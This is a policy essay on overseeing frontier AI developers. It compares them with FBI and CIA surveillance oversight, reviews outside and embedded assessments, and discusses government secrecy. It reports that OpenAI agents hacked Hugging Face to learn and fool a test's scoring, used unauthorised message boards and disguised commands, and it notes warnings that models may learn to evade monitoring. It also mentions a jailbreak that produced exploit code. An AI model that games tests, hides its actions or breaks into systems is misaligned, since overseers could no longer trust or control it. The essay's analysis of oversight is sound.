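An overseer that looks only for violations can miss harmful conduct that is legal. PCLOB found that FBI searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. In the year to April 2025, reviewers found none that failed the legal standard, though some lacked the required approval. There may be good reasons for the rise, but according to Eddington, Senator Ron Wyden says the FBI refused to explain it. Margulies has proposed a cap-and-trade system for the FBI's searches about Americans, which would limit total intrusion even if every search were lawful.

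Counting violations can also discourage useful work, because an agency that runs no searches commits no search violations. Several officials told the inspector general they worried that agents were searching too little and might miss threats, and some had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for improper searches. This evidence is mostly second-hand, since none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. AI developers have a similar incentive, because a company that faces penalties only for breaking its promises can reduce its risk of penalties by promising fewer tests.

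Looking only at capabilities can miss other harms and legal violations. A model may fall below every threshold for catastrophic risk and still leak medical records or encourage a teenager to harm himself. Developers can also break the law through their own conduct. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its controls, and testing its models' capabilities would not show whether that is true.

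The FBI's record suggests a lesson for AI developers: agents ran improper searches for years because some misunderstood the standard and the software let a single mistake spread to thousands of searches, so overseers should require approval in advance and check every case. That failure had three conditions:

- staff took many separate actions that could each break a rule;
- some of them misunderstood the rule;
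- the software let them break it by accident, or thousands of times at once, without anyone else's approval.

The lesson applies to a developer's procedures wherever its staff misunderstand a safety rule and can switch off a safeguard or skip a promised test without anyone else's approval. An inspector would have to find out how common that is. The lesson does not apply to judging whether a model is dangerous, because no rule lets a reviewer tell from a record whether the model will cause a catastrophe. A legislature could require developers to log every test they run with safeguards off, including the reason and who approved it, and have inspectors publish the share that broke the rules. For dangerous capabilities, developers should report how many independent trials they ran, how the trials differed from real use and how they scored cheating. An overseer can then repeat the most important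 tests, if it has access to the model.

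## How far outside assessors depend on the developer

Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the developer usually holds the only full record of what the model did. Intelligence overseers have the same problem. In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA refused to send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read more than six million pages in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later said that CIA personnel had removed more than 900 documents or pages from the system in 2010. The staff noticed because they had already seen some of them.

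The lesson would be that overseers who read an organisation's files on its own computers cannot be sure that nothing is missing, so they need an independent way to check. The cause has three conditions:

- the organisation holds nearly all the evidence;
- it runs the system on which the overseer reads that evidence;
- the overseer has little from elsewhere to compare it with.

The Senate committee could issue subpoenas and propose laws, but most outside assessors of AI developers have only the access a company agrees to give them.

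### Seven questions to ask about an assessment

Anyone deciding how much to trust an assessment should ask:

1. Who chose the assessor?
2. Who pays for the work, in money or in kind?
3. What can the assessor open, and who selects the records?
4. Whom may it interview, and can staff approach it without telling their managers?
5. How long does it have?
6. Who can edit the report?
7. What must the company do after a bad finding?

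Who chooses and pays an assessor can greatly affect what the assessor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much was due to payment alone. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a model's safety.

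### The August investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about how much the researchers depended on the company. METR took no fee, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

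OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the team's own reading supported this. But the period left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI and the team also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them, which a regulator would probably want to know about first.

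The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test the new set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a good check, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

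Some evidence no longer existed. On 6 July, while fixing the software that agents had been abusing, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy and erased the messages the agents had left on the old one. The team saw one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. The team also couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

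The team had six days on site, after OpenAI extended an initial two-day visit, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. That was far too short to read the transcripts, most of which ran to many millions of tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so at 250 words a minute a person would need 150 hours to read a transcript of 3 million tokens. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have 180 hours, enough to read one transcript of that length out of about 1,300 transcripts in total.

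They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, without making clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

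An assessor could reduce this dependence by using a model from another company. OpenAI would have good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the assessor could run a freely downloadable model on an isolated machine at OpenAI's offices. That model might be less capable, but the researchers could use disagreements between the two models to choose which transcripts to read themselves.

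OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except a general description of the terms. It let the team quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning in a private version, and the team paraphrased others. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers can at least see where something is missing. METR also depends on good relations with developers, and the researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

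The investigation was still useful. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test. The outside team found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it. It also found that at least 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands that agents had disguised, though only in small experiments. OpenAI supplied four times as many transcripts when asked, which suggests that it was not trying to bury bad news.

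All three conditions from the CIA case held at OpenAI, although there is no sign that the company removed anything to mislead the team. The lesson has to be adapted, because a private assessor cannot threaten a subpoena if records disappear. A developer should have to copy its logs before it wipes or repairs a system, and deposit the copy with someone outside the company. Hugging Face's logs were one independent source in the OpenAI case, but the next incident may leave no evidence outside the developer.

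### The November agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company for a period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their jobs differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
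| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview, and can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Samples from one training run; a narrower study than METR had proposed |
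| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI promised the assessors "deep access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. In September Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". Deep access can be limited to a few important systems, which would be far less than an employee has.

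In October, METR proposed that researchers assessing an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR would have less access than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

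Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

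The approved list could greatly affect whether assessors learn of a safety problem. If one employee in 100 knew about it, interviews with 20 people chosen at random would have an 18% chance of including someone who knew, and interviews with 200 an 87% chance. By choosing who is on the list, an honest company could raise those odds, and one that wanted to hide the problem could cut them to zero. Access to Slack matters for a similar reason, since an assessor reading the engineers' messages might have asked about May's strange network traffic before July.

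Some of the terms are better than they sound. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 working days for the August team. It will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR will set its own priorities within the training run, whereas in August it had to agree on seven questions with OpenAI in advance.

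Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, so it may value its independence. Still, a firm that helps debug a model should not certify it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, but an overseer should also ask which assessors are advising OpenAI and which are judging it.

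Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, also with access like an employee's. According to an opinion article in the Financial Express, Dario Amodei has argued that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The two companies have publicly promised much the same thing. Making such a promise is easier than writing a contract that specifies which databases an outsider may open, and the same seven questions should be asked about Anthropic's contracts as about OpenAI's.

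Anthropic has some record of accepting outside criticism. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. But METR also depends on Anthropic for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations from April 2025 to September 2026. METR did five of them in partnership with the model's developer, and the sixth covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

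### Which restrictions are justified

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. A stolen model could be worth billions to a rival or a foreign government, so it is sensible to make assessors work on site and stop them copying anything. Assessors such as METR also work with several competing developers and could accidentally reveal a method. Confidentiality agreements, cool-off periods and the redaction of technical methods from reports deal with that risk. None of this justifies stopping an assessor from reading safety records on site, since employees read them under similar promises of secrecy.

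Publication can be dangerous too. A report should not explain how to repeat an attack, and rivals could use long extracts of a model's reasoning to train their own models. That is a defensible reason for OpenAI's limit of 30 quotations, especially since OpenAI let the August team read the transcripts unredacted. The Financial Express article suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, while the public report still records the assessor's conclusion and any serious disagreement. That would work better than letting a company redact a report that may embarrass it.

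Secrecy does not justify letting OpenAI choose whom assessors interview. A busy company can reasonably limit the number of interviews, or exclude staff on unrelated secret projects, but the assessor should pick from the rest. Requiring Apollo to tell OpenAI when an employee contacts Apollo is harder to defend, because an employee with a safety concern may be afraid of being reported. SB 53 might not protect that employee, since it doesn't cover reports to outside assessors.

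The rule on confirming employees' statements is partly justified, because people get things wrong in conversation. But showing the company each statement before publication and printing its reply would be enough. OpenAI may also worry that California's lawyers could use an assessor's report as evidence or subpoena the private version, which is understandable for a defendant. If that worry makes companies keep assessors out, a legislature could limit the use of such reports in claims for penalties, while leaving the original logs available to the court.

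The FBI once required the Justice Department's inspector general to get similar permission. From 2010 it withheld certain records, including grand jury material and wiretap evidence, until senior officials approved their release. They usually approved, but the wait delayed his reviews, and he had to seek help from the department he was inspecting. Congress changed the law in 2016 to guarantee access. An AI assessor needs a similar right to safety records, with exceptions that the developer must justify to somebody else.

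### Audits under the White House accord

OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Signatories promise four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

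That wording lets the company make the most important decision, which is how well the monitor must work. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts to escape a test, and it catches half, the monitor is operating as intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm this without asking whether half is good enough.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, they are to announce how they will put internal controls in place, including some to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but they only "will aim" to have an independent board committee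 meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors may therefore start before the minimum standards exist. This need not be a problem if the auditors help show what the standards should cover, but the companies will write the standards themselves. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, citing the same statement, reports that the companies will coordinate through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing safety controls.

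Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't say who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could thus keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an assessor could audit controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

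The December statement makes the accord easier to check, since anyone can see on 1 January whether each company has named its auditor. The answers to the seven questions would be more useful, and a company could publish most of them without revealing secrets.

### What the FRONTIER Act could change

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give independent verification bodies a role in federal law. Today a developer can end an assessment by not renewing the agreement, and it can hire anyone it likes as an assessor, but a law could change both. Under the licensing that Freedman and Hadfield support, a verifier could lose its license if it passed a dangerous company to keep a client.

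Congress did something similar for company accounts after the Enron scandal. Listed companies still chose and paid their auditors, but from 2002 a public board registered and inspected the audit firms and could bar them from auditing listed companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests going further, by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund. With so few frontier developers and qualified assessors, random assignment would often produce a conflict of interest, so an official might have to choose each verifier from a short list.

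Even with a well-designed licence, Congress would have to specify in the Act what a verifier may examine and what happens after a bad report. It would also have to keep the federal standard at least as strict as the state laws it displaces, or the public could end up with less protection than the yearly audit requirement Illinois has enacted. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would avoid this.

A government tester can be more independent than a private one because it does not need the developer's money. But in the United States it still needs the developer's cooperation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the government 30 days with an advanced model before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. If CAISI, the federal testing centre, finds a serious danger during that time, it can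 warn the company and other agencies, but it cannot stop the release. It also has a reason to avoid offending a company that could decline to share its next model. Compulsory testing, which OpenAI has proposed, would remove that reason but would not let CAISI block a release.

A tester can be useful without the power to block a release. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot ground a plane, but it can subpoena evidence and publish its own conclusions, and the transportation department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Congress could give CAISI the same powers fairly cheaply. A company that rejected a safety warning would then have to explain why in public, and a court could later read the explanation.

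Blocking releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may simply have learned to evade monitoring. Tests before release would miss this, and nobody can rule it out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A federal tester would therefore need to see models during training and internal use, and be able to halt a particular experiment. The law could limit such an order to a few days unless a judge extended it, so a mistaken order would delay some research but not a product launch.

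## When government secrecy reaches AI developers

A federal tester with the power to halt experiments would bring the government's secrecy into the company. People can sue AI developers and hire their staff away, and outside assessors can sometimes get access, largely because developers are ordinary companies whose work is not classified. That could change as developers do more work for the military and the intelligence agencies. In 2026 the government twice acted against one developer on security grounds, and both disputes were partly about how much evidence the government had.

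### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

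The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The designation rested on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive one formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, after it had filed its first lawsuit.

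| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| View of the government's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample support" |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, finding that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). The Pentagon's own records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the label (Field, *Judge sides with Anthropic to temporarily block the Pentagon’s ban*, 2026). The government then had to file the full record behind its decision, and Lin called that record slim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also noted that the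 Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because the law they were applying is broader. It covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic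 as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon reasonably worries that a model could refuse an order during an operation and get soldiers killed. Writing for a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have addressed the risk by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. The majority's reading could also apply to other developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

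*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

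Two courts have examined the government's reasons with the company's lawyers arguing against them, a chance that targets of FISA surveillance hardly ever get. The next company may not get it, because the law that the Washington court applied lets the government show classified evidence to the judges alone. Outside groups told Lin that the punishment was discouraging open discussion of AI safety. A developer that expects to lose contracts for criticising the government may tell the public less about how its models could be misused.

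### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

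Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from the company. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in it, that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about certain countries but applied its restrictions to foreigners from every country, and did not explain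 what military uses the models enabled. The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak is more worrying if foreign spies can use it. Still, neither the letter nor the verbal briefing, as Anthropic describes it, showed that the spies would gain much.

Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak after getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government may have had intelligence that it couldn't share. But no other department had to check the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none, according to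 S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June with questions about the order, they were relying on public accounts and outside experts to understand it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Suing would have been harder than it was against the Pentagon, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law that usually lets courts review agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and according to the Harvard essay, the company has a good argument. Someone who sends Fable a question gets back an answer, not the technology itself, so the government may have been restricting something that isn't an export.

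Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power to test them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government thus won several concessions without having to prove its case, and the public cannot see all of the terms.

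In the surveillance cases, the agency kept secrets from its overseers, whereas here the overseer kept its evidence from the company. Anthropic could at least tell its customers and the press what had happened. In 2004 the FBI demanded a customer's records from Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, and forbade him to tell anyone. He could not publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010. If the June letter had come with a similar ban, users would have lost two models without knowing why.

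Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute. Such a statute could let officials block a release within hours but require a judge's approval to extend the block, as with an order halting an experiment. If the evidence were classified, a lawyer with a security clearance could see it on the company's behalf.

### The Super Intelligence Force

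On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become intelligence director only in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

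The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action. It will also review how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents, and suggest better responses under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The announcement gave it no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

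The Jerusalem Post credited "Trump's AI task force", presumably this one, with the deadline for outside auditors that six companies accepted on 3 December. That work was fairly open, since the White House published the dates.

The law makes the intelligence director responsible for protecting the agencies' sources and methods. If the force recommends sending incident reports to his office, officials could more easily keep them from the public and from state regulators. Clayton's appointment does not turn AI developers into intelligence contractors, however. The force also has civilian leaders, and its remit includes consumers and religious organisations, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

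The leaders' other jobs could also create conflicts of interest. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court while buying from its rivals. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who wants America to win a race may not want to hear that the leading company should stop. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring that incident reports go to its own committees at the same time as they go to these officials.

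### What secrecy could change

Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. Research that a developer funds with its own money therefore normally stays unclassified, however dangerous it is. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which a law that Congress first passed in 1946 makes secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI but has not. For now, classified information mostly reaches developers through their government contracts.

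The state secrets privilege protected Jeppesen, the CIA's contractor, from a lawsuit, but it can also hurt a contractor. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies building a stealth aircraft for the Navy blamed the government for their delays. The Supreme Court found that courts could not rule on that defence without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they had been before the suit. A developer accused of failing on a classified project could lose its best argument the same way. There is no known public example of the privilege blocking a suit over a frontier developer's models. If the government claimed it over classified work, a suit about the same company's public chatbot could still go ahead.

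Staff who work on classified contracts need clearances, which carry a lifelong duty of silence. An engineer who saw a dangerous test on such a project could not normally describe it to California's Attorney General, even under SB 53. The number of researchers this affects is not public. The June order went further by locking Anthropic's own foreign employees out of the new models. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The order was probably easiest to defend legally for employees who handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

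The order's terms also covered organisations based abroad, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The American government thus restricted an ally's oversight body, perhaps without meaning to. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Neither measure classified a model, and the controls on Anthropic ended within three weeks.

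### Should developers have military-grade security?

The first argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent theft. A foreign state that stole a model's weights could remove the safeguards and run the model on its own computers, beyond the reach of American law and monitoring. The theft would also save that state years of research, leaving the developer with a smaller lead and less time for caution. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study, describes 38 ways to attack model weights and five levels of security. It argues that stopping the most capable states would require help from national security agencies.

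Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an essay the same year, *Situational Awareness*. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, work done in the kind of sealed rooms where officials read classified files, strict vetting, and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. He expected the government to eventually take over the most advanced work. Individual companies have adopted weaker versions of some of these proposals, such as restricting which colleagues may discuss a project.

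Government secrecy around AI development would also keep out most of the people who might notice a mistake. The American nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission had real secrets to protect from the Soviet Union, but its officials also used classification to protect themselves. In a 1947 memo, one official told colleagues to classify documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The memo became public only in the 1990s.

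The risk of theft justifies tight control of the weights and the most valuable research methods, but not hiding how many times agents escaped or whether someone turned off the monitoring, because a spy could not build a model from either fact. Military-grade security also would not stop rivals from querying a public model millions of times and training their own on the answers. Preventing this would require limiting who can use the product.

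### Signs that a developer needs agency-style oversight

| Sign | Position in December 2026 | What an overseer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The government claims the state secrets privilege over a developer's work | No public example known | A judge or tribunal that can see the secrets |
| Safety staff need clearances for their ordinary work | Apparently only on classified projects | Cleared inspectors, and a protected way for staff to reach them |
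| A security order shuts out an outside assessor | The June order covered foreign ones until the controls ended | Cleared assessors who can appeal |
| An order forbids the developer to mention it | The June order did not stop Anthropic | A time limit and automatic review by a judge |
| Incident reports go to security agencies but not to civilian regulators | The Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how reports reach the government | A duty to inform Congress |
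| The federal government becomes a major source of revenue | Anthropic's $200 million contract equals about 0.3% of its yearly revenue | Less reliance on pressure from customers and investors |

An overseer should apply these signs to each project rather than to the whole company. The same developer could run a chatbot that any injured user can sue over and train a military model that cannot be discussed in court. Ordinary lawsuits and audits would still work for the chatbot, but overseeing the military model would require people with security clearances and the power to demand records. If the developer moved most of its frontier training into classified projects, those people would have to do most of the oversight.

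Some of the signs are hard for outsiders to see, since a company may not be free to say how many of its staff hold clearances. Revenue is easier to check at a listed company such as Anthropic, because American accounting rules require it to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue. The whole federal government counts as one customer under these rules.

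## Which surveillance lessons survive, one by one

Most frontier AI work is still unclassified, so its overseers mostly deal with ordinary companies. The table applies the five-step test to ten lessons that people draw from the surveillance record. No named author has compared all ten, so the verdicts are inferences from the evidence, and some are close calls.

| Lesson | Why oversight of surveillance failed | Is the condition present among AI developers? | Verdict |
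|---|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on the organisation's own description | Overseers had no other source | Yes, especially in the American states | Carries over |
| Give overseers technical staff | Judges did not know which questions to ask | Yes, in most places | Carries over |
| Put an opposing advocate in closed proceedings | The court heard only one side | Only if an overseer makes binding decisions in private | Carries over with changes |
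| Publish how rules are interpreted | Officials kept their reading of the law secret | Yes, but companies do much of the interpreting | Carries over with changes |
| Protect insiders who report | People who knew of problems feared punishment | Yes, but the punishment is mostly financial | Carries over with changes |
| Require public statistics | Legislators could not see the scale of the surveillance | Yes, but nobody agrees on what to count | Carries over with changes |
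| Make powers expire | Powers outlasted the reasons for them | No, because safety rules restrain developers | Does not carry over |
| Guard overseers against vacancies and removal | A president could empty the overseer's seats | Yes, for federal overseers | Carries over with changes |
| Give individuals notice and a tribunal | Victims did not know, and courts turned them away | Rarely both at once | Does not carry over, except for notice of break-ins |
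| Require approval for each target | No judge considered individual targets | No, because most dangerous work has no target | Does not carry over |

### Do not rely on the organisation's own description

The FBI's unrecorded search filter had been in the bureau's system for ten years before Justice Department lawyers noticed it while reviewing a field office, according to PCLOB's staff. Until then, the lawyers and the FISA court had judged the FBI's searches from incomplete records.

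The overseers had only the agency's account of its own system, as with the NSA's alert list. California's officials likewise depend on developers' accounts of their own systems, so the lesson applies to them too.

The filter probably did little damage, but this is a poor argument against inspections because nobody could have known it before the lawyers looked. PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risk was minimal, since the filter nearly always just narrowed an earlier search. Developers have more to fear from a false report than the FBI does, since a court can penalise them for it. But penalties work less well on people who sincerely believe that a wrong description is right.

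AI companies may be easier to check than intelligence agencies. In May 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to set up near-real-time monitoring of its searches within a year. OpenAI's monitoring can already raise an alert within 15 minutes, as it did in September 2026. A legislature could require developers to send their overseer a copy of each serious alert when it happens.

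### Give overseers technical staff

From 2008 the FISA court approved the NSA's collection from internet cables without knowing that the equipment could not always separate one message from others travelling with it, such as everything listed in a webmail inbox. The government told the court about this in May 2011, and the NSA then checked a random sample of 50,440 items by hand. Judge John Bates concluded that the agency might be collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year and ruled that some of its procedures for handling them were unconstitutional.

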